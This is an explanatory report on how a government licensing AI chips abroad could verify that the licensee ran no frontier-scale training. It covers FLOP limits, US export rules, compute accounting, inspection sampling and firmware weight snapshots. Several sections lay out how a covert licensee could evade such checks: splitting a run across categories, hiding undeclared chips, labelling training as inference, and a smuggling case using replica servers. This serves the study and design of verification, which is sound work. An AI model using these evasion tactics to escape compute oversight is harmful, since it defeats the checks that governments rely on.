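# Proving the absence of prohibited training across a licensee's chip fleet

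## What a ban on frontier training asks a chip licensee to prove

Export controls on AI chips let a government decide who abroad may have the processors used to train and run AI. When a sale requires a license, the government can refuse the sale, allow it, or allow it with conditions. One possible condition would let a foreign buyer run chatbots and train small models on the chips, but forbid any training run as large as those behind the most advanced systems. The licensee is the company or state body that holds or operates the chips under such conditions.

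The arrangement appeals to both sides because it lets some trade go ahead. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit made this case early, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He argued that if the United States and China could agree on permitted uses for controlled chips, and could check that Chinese companies kept to them, they might prevent or reverse further restrictions. Checking is hard because permitted and forbidden work run on the same machines. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge makes reactor fuel or bomb material depending on its configuration and how long it runs. The licensing government would want proof that no prohibited training took place, and that proof has to cover every chip, every hour of use and any outside hardware the chips could have worked with.

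### Chips, models and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers by doing many thousands of calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Operators usually mount eight chips in a server and join the servers into a cluster with fast links, so that thousands of chips can work on one task. Those links matter as much as raw speed. Shavit separates data-center chips from gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 because gaming cards have less bandwidth between them.

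A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Limits on training apply to the total number of FLOP used, rather than to FLOP per second, which measures speed. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A training run is frontier-scale if its total computation exceeds the limit set by the rule in question.

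A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a procedure for turning text into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in stages:

- Pretraining comes first. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A common approximation puts the cost at 6 FLOP per weight per token: 2 for the prediction and 4 for working out the adjustment. A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or just under 10^26 FLOP.
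- Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance of good answers to customers' questions. It usually costs a small fraction of pretraining.
- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts score.

Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed and only the prediction step remains, which takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

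Total computation is a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are a government's real concern. Shavit puts it first among the properties a monitor could check because it has tracked capability well, but adds that scale could not yet reliably predict a model's abilities on particular tasks. A rule could instead be based on the training data, the share of training done by reinforcement learning, or test scores. The practical advantage of a FLOP limit is that outsiders can bound the computation used from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

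### Where inference becomes training

Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference, so a licensee cannot simply offer to do only inference and have a verifier look for signs of anything else. In a typical run, the model receives a mathematics or programming problem and generates many attempts at a solution. A checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software then adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. While the model generates attempts, the chips do the same token-by-token calculation they would do for a paying customer, and only the later adjustment is training in the older sense.

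How much of a run goes to writing depends on the run's design. Suppose the software keeps one attempt in eight for adjusting the weights, and call the number of weights N. For each token it keeps, the chips use 8 × 2N = 16N FLOP for writing and another 6N for adjustment, so writing makes up 73 percent of the computation. If the software keeps every attempt, that share falls to 25 percent. Writing can still take most of the time, because producing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle while it waits for data from memory. If writing runs at 10 percent of the chip's top speed and adjustment at 40 percent, writing takes 57 percent of the hours.

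So confirming that a chip spent the month generating text does not rule out that it spent the month on a training run. Measurement also cannot settle which computation counts as training. A reinforcement learning run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP that trains on only one in eight of the attempts it generates would break a limit of 10^26 if generating the attempts counts, but would use only about 4 × 10^25 if just the weight updates count. The recitals of the EU's AI Act count synthetic data generation towards training, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. That closes the loophole, but a licensee can store text it generated for customers in March and train on it in September, which arguably turns some of March's inference into training after the fact. Before anyone could prove compliance, a license would have to specify which operations count toward the limit and whether a licensee that starts from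 someone else's published model inherits the computation already in it.

### The prover and the verifier

Shavit describes two roles. The prover, here the licensee, develops or runs the AI systems and wants to show that it follows the rules. The verifier, here the licensing government or its agent, can request disclosures and other actions from the prover, but it may not take everything. Shavit's design has to keep the prover's weights, training data and settings confidential, since few companies would accept a check that handed their trade secrets to a foreign government.

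Shavit assumes the verifier faces a "covert adversary", a prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. This adversary may be highly skilled, and Shavit wants the system to withstand government hacking groups that are ready to tamper with hardware, software and supply chains. Because a covert adversary does not cheat when it expects exposure, a check can deter it without being certain to catch it. A licensee that openly breaks its terms falls outside the problem, since nobody needs an inspection to notice.

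The assumption fits some licensees better than others. Shavit had in mind either a government overseeing companies on its own territory, where it can impose civil and criminal penalties, or states checking one another under a treaty, as when Russia admitted US inspectors to its missile sites in return for assurance about American missiles. A chip license fits neither case well. The licensing government may have little power to punish a foreign company directly, and it offers no inspections of its own data centers in exchange. Its main leverage is its control over future shipments. A licensee that wants more chips, spare parts or newer models has good reason to keep looking compliant. One that already has all the chips it needs has much less reason, so a given chance of detection deters it less.

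### US rules in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. For years its controls covered chips that Chinese companies bought but not chips they rented. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules.

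The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

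*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, at one data center or across several that share work as a unified whole. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so the threshold falls at 750 such chips. If a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a license at that point. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get one or "face future export restrictions".

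A second requirement depends only on the destination. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion (chips being passed on to prohibited buyers). Shipments to companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter or other shipper reports them.

BIS gives training a prominent place in its stated aims, writing that the restrictions will undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. But it later describes the computing power it wants to control as power for "training or running" them, and the license requirement depends on who receives the capacity and how much, with no separate treatment for training. The only exemption by type of work is for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. The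 threshold also doesn't correspond to a FLOP limit, because it measures computing speed rather than the total amount of computation. At 40 percent of top speed, 750 chips would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Many data centers would therefore need a license even though they are too small to complete a frontier-scale run in any useful time.

The duties that come with the rule concern customers more than workloads. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership. An earlier rule has more detailed terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, opened case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other things,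 the applicant must:

- submit the buyer's procedures for screening customers, and describe the physical security of the site;
- list the intended remote users in China and seven other places, among them Russia and Iran;
- verify, where the chips are for rent, that the operator or its customers will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission;
- have an independent US laboratory confirm the chips' specifications before export, which the lab may do on a sample from each batch.

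The clause on weights only makes sense if BIS expects training to take place. The laboratory test establishes what a chip is at export, but not how it is used afterward. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate" but does not specify any.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The framework would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of certain closed models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster notes that the export classification for model weights has also been removed.

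Neither January's published certifications nor the license requirements BIS announced in November include a ban on frontier training or a limit in FLOP. Such a ban is a proposed condition, which BIS could readily add during case-by-case review. Individual licenses can carry unpublished conditions, so one may already include such a ban. The November rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the way it adds up linked sites as points for companies to contest.

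### The example fleet

A concrete fleet makes it possible to put sizes on violations. Let the licensee hold 100,000 chips of the H100's class, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. No large job runs at top speed, because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. The share of top speed that goes into useful work is the utilization, and 40 percent is a reasonable round figure for a well-run training job. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so the fleet can do

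100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

in that time. The result moves with the assumptions: at 50 percent utilization it would be 3.9 × 10^26. By the measure in the November rule the fleet has a TPP of 1.6 billion, about 133 times the threshold.

Using every chip, the fleet would pass 10^25 FLOP in just under three days and 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A licensee hiding a prohibited run would more likely use part of the fleet and take longer. The number of chips it would need, at the same speed and utilization, is as follows.

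| Length of the run | Chips needed for 10^25 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,645 (9.6% of the fleet) | 96,451 (96%) |
| 90 days | 3,215 (3.2%) | 32,150 (32%) |
| 365 days | 793 (0.8%) | 7,928 (7.9%) |

A model that takes a year to train on few chips lags behind those of rivals who used more. The verifier's task also depends heavily on the compute limit. A run of 10^26 operations completed in a quarter ties up a third of the fleet, which would be hard to explain. For a run of 10^25 operations spread over a year, the licensee could keep more than 99,000 chips on permitted work and show the verifier the records of every one of them, while the remaining chips did the prohibited training.

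## Why proving absence requires complete coverage

A licensee can support the claim "we trained model X as declared" with one good record. It hands over the training code, the data and saved copies of the weights, and the verifier reruns a few short stretches of the training on machines that both sides trust to see whether the results match. For a positive claim like this, the verifier only has to check that the declaration is accurate, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. The licensee's other uses of its chips don't affect whether the claim is true.

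The claim "We trained nothing above the limit" can be false even if every record is accurate, because the records may omit one run that exceeded the limit. For example, a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP fits on less than 1 percent of the example fleet.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes proving absence as an asymmetric burden of proof. It suggests using proof by exhaustion, a method from formal logic that involves listing every possibility and ruling each one out. This works only if the list is finite. The number of chips is finite and roughly known, so each hour of chip time that the verifier can tie to permitted work reduces the largest prohibited training run that could be hidden in the remaining hours. Data and algorithms are harder to bound because they take up so little space. The paper concedes that an account based on known chips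 would miss secretly made ones. For a single licensee, the more likely gap is hardware it bought or rented elsewhere.

### Three conditions that together rule out a run

Baker and colleagues start from declarations. An organization reports which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. The verifier can conclude that no large violation took place if three things are true:

- Every declared use is accurate and compliant. A licensee could fail this by describing a training run as customer service, or by honestly declaring a run that breaks the rule and hoping nobody notices.
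- The declared clusters have no undeclared uses.
- No undeclared clusters exist, whether inside a known data center, at a secret site or scattered across many small ones.

The conclusion follows because any large computation by the licensee falls into one of three cases. If it ran on an undeclared cluster, the third condition is false. If it ran on a declared cluster but the licensee left it out of the records, the second is false. If it appears in the records, then by the first condition it was what the licensee said it was and stayed within the rule. Baker and colleagues designed the scheme to cover every case, starting from the distinction that nuclear inspectors draw between a "correct" declaration and a "complete" one.

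Many technical proposals deal with only part of this. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier records a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data center, and the prover must later show that its declared work produces the same traffic. That would expose undeclared work on the cluster, but it would not show whether the declared work was allowed or whether the prover has other clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware proposals, describes a monitoring processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The processor's count of the chip's operations could support a claim that certain work did not happen, but only for chips sealed in such cases.

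### The weakest link, and violations that add up

A licensee needs only one place to hide a training run, and a rational one will choose the place where the verifier is least likely to find it. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose the verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a run that the licensee misdescribes, a 90 percent chance of catching one left out of the records of declared chips, and a 20 percent chance of catching one on chips the verifier doesn't know about. The system's detection probability is then about 20 percent, and raising the 95 to 99 would not change that. This assumes that the licensee can afford the option least likely to be detected. A secret data center might be the safest place for a run but too expensive to build, which would push the licensee toward a riskier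 option.

The rule also assumes that the whole violation falls within one category, but Baker and colleagues note that small violations in several categories can add up to a large one. They address this by setting a stricter limit within each category, for instance half the overall limit where there are two, and tightening it again wherever a category splits further.

Suppose a ban covers training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP, and three checks each detect any violation above 10^26 FLOP in their own category and nothing smaller. A licensee splits one run across the three categories, doing 4 × 10^25 FLOP labeled as customer service, 3.5 × 10^25 in unrecorded hours on declared chips, and 3 × 10^25 on chips rented under another name. The run totals 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which breaks the ban, but none of the checks detects it.

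To close the gap, the three category limits must sum to no more than 10^26. If they are equal, each is about 3.3 × 10^25. Each check must then be able to detect about 10,700 chips instead of 32,150 for a 90-day run, and about 2,640 instead of 7,928 for a year-long run. A verifier that can account for declared chips precisely, but knows only roughly what the licensee rents, could instead allow 10^25 for each of the first two categories and 8 × 10^25 for outside hardware.

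A licensee that splits a run into three parts has to get past three checks instead of one. If each check has an independent 30 percent chance of catching its part, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent, and the licensee would do better to put the whole run where the chance of detection is 20 percent. If each check has a 5 percent chance, the combined chance is 14 percent, and splitting is the better choice.

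This tightening can go only so far. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and warn that approximate methods may have difficulty distinguishing small violations from statistical noise. A limit of 10^26 FLOP mostly falls within that range. With a limit of 10^25, split three ways and spread over a year, each check would have to detect about 264 chips, or 0.25% of the example fleet.

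### Two ways to clear a chip

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives two main ways to show that known chips did not carry out a large training run. A verifier can show either that the chips were incapable of it or that enough of their hours were spent on other work.

Chips may be incapable of prohibited training because of their type, because a site has too few of them, or because of how they are connected. An operator could, for example, group chips into pods of 128 whose external links can carry text but are too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training. Such a limit holds even if the workload records are incomplete or false. A small number of chips at a site is weaker evidence, since newer training methods let distant sites work on one model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could safely ignore even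 sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips.

The analysis is also about pretraining, and the argument is weaker for reinforcement learning. A pod that cannot share training updates can still generate the attempts that a reinforcement learning run learns from, and generating them took 73 percent of the computation in the earlier example. Unless the license counts only weight updates, chips that are "incapable of training" could perform most of the computation for a prohibited run.

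The other route is compute accounting, in which the licensee shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The example fleet has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them, so the verifier would have to tie at least 68 percent of the fleet's time to permitted work. A cheater may run its chips more efficiently, and ruling out the run even at full utilization raises that share to 87 percent. Unexplained time also accumulates, so 10 percent in each of four 90-day periods adds up to 86 million chip-hours, enough for the whole run at 40 percent utilization.

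An honest operator's records can have gaps too. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator that leaves out these repeats declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest operator could use the difference for prohibited work and give the same explanation.

The two routes work well together. If 70,000 chips sit in pods that cannot take part in prohibited training, the verifier can concentrate on the hours of the other 30,000, which would need about 96 days to perform 10^26 FLOP.

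### What a license covers that a treaty does not, and the reverse

Treaty proposals try to account for all the chips in a country. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would trace chips through the supply chain, on the reasoning that even a classified government program probably got its chips through traceable channels at some point. Inspectors would then visit suspected sites to check whether chips are there. A license, by contrast, binds one buyer. The licensing government can start from the known number of chips it allowed the exporter to ship, but it has no general right to look for others.

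Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, observe that US records of license applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not the current stock at a site. General record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although BIS requires both logs and twice-yearly reports from one class of pre-approved data centers. Buyers can also resell chips, and chipmakers and server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods.

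The exporter knows still less about the rest of the licensee's computing power. The licensee may own older chips or chips from other makers, buy smuggled ones, or rent. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a customer can spread its work over several cloud providers so that none of them sees the total, and suggest that providers pool information as banks do to detect fraud. The November rule on remote access helps somewhat with Chinese customers, but two providers could each supply 400 H100-class chips and stay under its threshold, and the 800 chips together could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. The threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centers, but a provider that sees only its own half of the work may not realize that it is linked to another.

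A government can reduce this blind spot by requiring the buyer, as a condition of the license, to declare every chip it owns or rents, from any source. The verifier could then test that declaration, which is easier than searching with no starting point.

### Three versions of the negative claim

How much the verifier has to cover depends on what the license requires the licensee to prove. Three similar wordings permit different things.

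| Claim | What could happen without making it false | What the verifier must cover |
|---|---|---|
| "No prohibited run took place on these chips" | The licensee trains on other hardware, or does half of a run on these chips | Every licensed chip and its hours |
| "This licensee carried out no prohibited run" | A customer uses the licensed chips for a run of its own | All hardware that the licensee and its affiliates own, rent or borrow |
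| "These chips contributed to no prohibited run anywhere" | The licensee trains entirely on other hardware | Every licensed chip and its hours, and where the results went |

The claim "no run on these chips" is the easiest to check, because the exporter knows how many chips to ask about, but it is also easy to get around. A licensee could train for 90 days on 16,000 licensed chips and 16,150 others and reach 10^26 FLOP. The licensed chips would have done only half of that computation, so the claim would be literally true.

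The claim "no run by this licensee" removes that loophole, but the verifier has to establish what hardware the company controls through subsidiaries, partners and cloud accounts. The verifier must also establish that no undeclared clusters exist. The license must specify whose run it is when a customer rents the licensee's chips to train a model.

The claim "These chips contributed to no run anywhere" is closest to what an exporting government would want to know about its exports. It implies the first claim, since a run carried out entirely on the licensed chips would count as a contribution. Listing every large run in the world is infeasible, so the verifier would have to start from the chips and check that each sizeable job was self-contained and that its output went to permitted uses. Slow outside links would make it harder to share training updates with chips elsewhere, but they wouldn't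 stop a customer from buying text generated on the licensed chips and training on it abroad.

Taken literally, this claim is false if a single chip contributes to a prohibited run for an hour, so the claim needs to specify a minimum contribution. If the license set that minimum at one percent of a 10^26 FLOP limit, the verifier would have to detect a contribution of 10^24 FLOP, which is what 322 chips would do in 90 days. Even if the verifier could do this, the licensee could still train a prohibited model entirely on other hardware. A government that wants to prevent the licensee from training a frontier model, and also to prevent the chips it licensed from being used in anyone else's frontier runs, needs both the second and third claims.

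### Why the answer is a probability with a size attached

If the three conditions were certain, the conclusion would be too. In practice each check can miss something, and Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier might settle for 90 percent confidence. Arms control verification has long involved similar uncertainty. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, then US secretary of state, who told Congress in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

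The chance that a check would catch a violation differs from the chance that the licensee complied. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of violations and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would lower the verifier's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20 percent to about 2 percent, or from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

The probability of detection also depends on the size of the violation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many random inspections the United States would need to find chips hidden on its territory. In this scenario, the cheater splits a training run among groups of 16 chips and hides each group behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 sites could host such a group. The inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years.

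| Size of the run | Hidden sites | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

A bigger run needs more sites, so inspectors come across one sooner. Parshall assumes that every visit to a guilty site uncovers the chips, and that inspectors have reliable grid data and can enter private premises. A licensing government would have neither the data nor the access abroad, so the figures are more useful for showing how steeply inspection effort falls as runs get larger than for forecasting the effort a license would require. A meaningful result would be, for example, that the checks would have had a 95 percent chance of detecting prohibited training if the licensee had done more than 10^26 FLOP of it this year. That result would not rule out a smaller amount of prohibited training.

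The probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the licensee stands to gain and lose. According to a formula Parshall takes from the literature on inspections, a rational actor cheats only if its chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 50 percent chance is enough to deter when the gain and the penalty are equal, but it takes 91 percent when the penalty is a tenth of the gain. A licensee that no longer needs more shipments may be closer to the second case.

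### Refusing access

A licensee that expects an inspection to expose it can try to keep the inspectors out. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could presume a violation in that case, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the rules could make the refusal itself a procedural breach. The verifier could then prove a breach with a single record that inspectors arrived on a certain day and the licensee would not let them in, even if it can never prove that a secret training run took place.

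The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in a member state, and the inspected state cannot refuse. No state has used this right so far, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). A licensing government can require buyers to accept similar inspections as a term of the license and stop shipments if they don't comply. The host country may also be under pressure, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

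Refusal is weaker evidence than a discovered run, since a compliant company may also refuse in order to protect trade secrets or a military customer. Baker and colleagues write that before reaching a verdict, a verifier can ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, or have the clusters switched off in the meantime. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a prover can't commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones.

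On-site inspections can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, accused of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the charges, inspectors saw non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already left for China. One of the defendants allegedly attended the visit posing as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

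## How many chips inspectors must sample

Inspectors can't examine each of 100,000 chips. But a large training run occupies thousands of chips, and if every chip keeps some evidence of its work, finding that evidence on one of them is enough to expose the run. In Shavit's proposal, the verifier therefore closely examines a small random sample and works out what finding no evidence of prohibited training there implies about the remaining chips.

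### The chance of drawing a chip with evidence

Suppose a fraction q of the chips carries evidence of a violation. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of catching at least one such chip is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 10 percent of the chips carry evidence, inspectors who sample 22 chips at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that does, and sampling 29 raises the chance to 95 percent. Only the fraction of chips carrying evidence matters, so a sample of 22 works as well for a fleet of a million as for a fleet of 100,000.

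In practice inspectors would not pick the same chip twice on one visit. Each clean chip they set aside makes the next draw slightly more likely to hit. If d chips out of C carry evidence, n draws without replacement all miss with probability

If d of a licensee's C chips were used for prohibited training, the probability that a random sample of n different chips includes none of them is (C − d)/C × (C − d − 1)/(C − 1) × … × (C − d − n + 1)/(C − n + 1).

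At a site where 10 of 100 chips hold evidence, this correction lowers the required sample from 22 to 20. For a fleet of 100,000, it is negligible. In plant-health inspection, *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, likewise uses the exact calculation for small lots and simpler approximations for large ones.

Nuclear inspectors choose their sample sizes in a similar way. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For chips, a FLOP limit can replace the significant quantity because it determines the minimum number of chips a violation needs.

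A clean sample can show, with a known level of confidence, that q, the share of chips carrying evidence, is below a specified level, but it can never show that q is zero. The North American Plant Protection Organization tells its inspectors the same about infestations. After 18 clean draws, a chip verifier could say with 90 percent confidence that less than about 12 percent of the fleet, or 12,000 chips in the example fleet, carries evidence.

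### A trace on every chip

Sampling depends on chips keeping evidence, which they don't do by default. Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights and updates it at every step. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its low-level software, interrupt the work at random moments and copy that piece to the licensee's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice only that exact data could produce.

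The firmware then stores the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and waits for confirmation before resuming work. The weights stay with the licensee. An inspector who later finds the hash can ask for the matching weights and a training transcript, which is a record of the run that produced them.

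Snapshots must be taken at random times because a licensee that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. They must also be infrequent because every other chip in a synchronized run may have to wait while one chip saves its copy of the weights. Shavit's calculations use 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. If a chip takes random snapshots at an average rate of f per day and works on a run for t days, it records at least one snapshot of that run with probability 1 − e^(−ft), where e is about 2.718. At Shavit's rate, the probability is 95 percent after 30 days.

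Shavit acknowledged that this design has open problems. For example, different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to know where to look. The design also requires chips to run only approved firmware, and he notes that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to enforce limits on cryptocurrency mining.

### From run size to sample size

Shavit's formula turns the size of a run into a number of chips to inspect. It uses seven quantities:

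- H, the size of the run in FLOP
- a, the FLOP one chip can do in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- C, the number of chips in the fleet
- f, the number of snapshots per chip per day
- T_m, the number of days between inspections
- p, the detection probability the verifier wants

The run takes H/a chip-days. Spread over T days, it needs at least H/(aT) chips, which make up a share H/(aTC) of the fleet. A chip in that group has recorded a snapshot within one inspection interval with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). A random draw therefore finds evidence with probability

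q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)).

Inspectors come T/T_m times during the run and draw s chips each time, which makes s × T/T_m draws in total. All of them miss with probability (1 − q)^(s·T/T_m). Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for s gives

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × T_m/T.

The result is slightly cautious because a chip that has worked on the run for two or three intervals is more likely to hold a snapshot than the formula allows for.

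Shavit calculates how many inspections per year would give a 90 percent detection probability for several real and projected models. His results for an owner with 100,000 H100 chips are as follows.

| Training computation | Chips needed to train in one year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP (projected) | 314 | 771 |
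| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP (projected) | 4,030 | 60 |

Shavit's caption gives T as 30 days, but the numbers fit a one-year run with inspections every 30 days. A 30-day run would give about 758 and 45 inspections per year in the last two rows, so the error makes little difference.

For a fixed run size, the number of chips inspectors must sample grows in proportion to the fleet, because the run uses a smaller share of a larger fleet. Shavit uses this to estimate how many inspectors would be needed worldwide. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of about 10^25 FLOP that inspectors should catch within 30 days of its end. They would have to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that takes about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

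### Samples for the example fleet

This example uses a 90-day training run, monthly inspections, 0.1 snapshots per chip per day and a 90 percent probability of detection. Shavit assumes that chips work at full speed, which favors the cheater because the run then needs fewer chips. At the 40 percent utilization used earlier for this fleet, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors could sample fewer chips.

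| Size of the run | Chips at full speed | Sample per month | Chips at 40% of full speed | Sample per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,860 | about 6 | 32,150 | about 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,286 | about 62 | 3,215 | about 25 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 129 | about 628 | 322 | about 251 |

The full-speed figures are the safer basis for a license, because the verifier can't know how efficiently a cheater runs its chips. Sampling six chips a month gives a 54 percent chance of catching the run of 10^26 FLOP at the first inspection, 79 percent by the second and 90 percent by the third, when the run is over. A government that wants to stop a run partway needs a larger sample or a lower threshold.

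The snapshot rate affects the sample size only when it is low. With ten times as many snapshots, inspectors would still need to sample about 6 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. With a tenth as many, most of the chips in the run would have no snapshot after a month, and inspectors would need to sample about 23.

A licensee might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit shows that this barely helps, because halving the number of chips doubles the length of the run and therefore the number of inspections during it. Across the cases he plots, including runs stretched a hundredfold, the detection probability falls by less than 5 percent. In the example fleet, sampling six chips a month would have an 89 percent chance of catching a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a year.

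Training faster makes a cheater easier to catch. The whole fleet at full speed could finish 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. About a third of the chips would record no snapshot in that time, but six random draws would still have a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one chip that did.

### Runs just over the limit, and shared runs

Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, H. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run is not incriminating, because the licensee could have stopped training before passing the limit. Only later snapshots are incriminating, and a run that barely passes the limit leaves very few of them. Shavit therefore applies the formula to the second H FLOP. For the example fleet, sampling six chips a month gives a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP whose second half takes 90 days.

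A smaller overshoot is harder to catch. A run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on 12,860 chips exceeds the limit only during its last nine days, and the next sample of six would have about a 38 percent chance of exposing it. Later samples could still find the hashes if they remain on the chips.

A government that wants to catch every run above 10^26 FLOP can set the license limit at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and sample about 12 chips a month. Compliant licensees then may not train models between those two sizes. Shavit also suggests that violations of less than twice the limit may not matter much, because extra computation reduces a model's errors only slowly.

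Sharing a run with other hardware weakens sampling far more. If the licensed chips supply only a tenth of a run of 10^26 FLOP, the run uses 1,286 of them instead of 12,860, and the required sample rises from 6 chips a month to 62. To enforce the one percent minimum contribution considered earlier, inspectors would have to sample 628 chips a month.

Shavit worries that several chip owners could each contribute a little to one training run. He proposes that an international verifier monitor all of them as if they were a single owner. That might work under a treaty, but a licensing government has no right to sample chips it never licensed. So it has to sample enough of its licensee's chips to detect the smallest contribution it wants to catch, whatever the size of the finished model.

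### Chips outside the draw

Inspectors who sample at random from the licensee's list learn nothing about chips missing from it. If the licensee leaves 12,860 chips off its declaration, inspectors could examine all of the remaining 87,140 without finding a trace of the run. Sampling from the list does test whether the listed chips exist and still belong to the licensee. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to pick chips on the data-center floor and look them up in the list, which works only in the buildings they visit.

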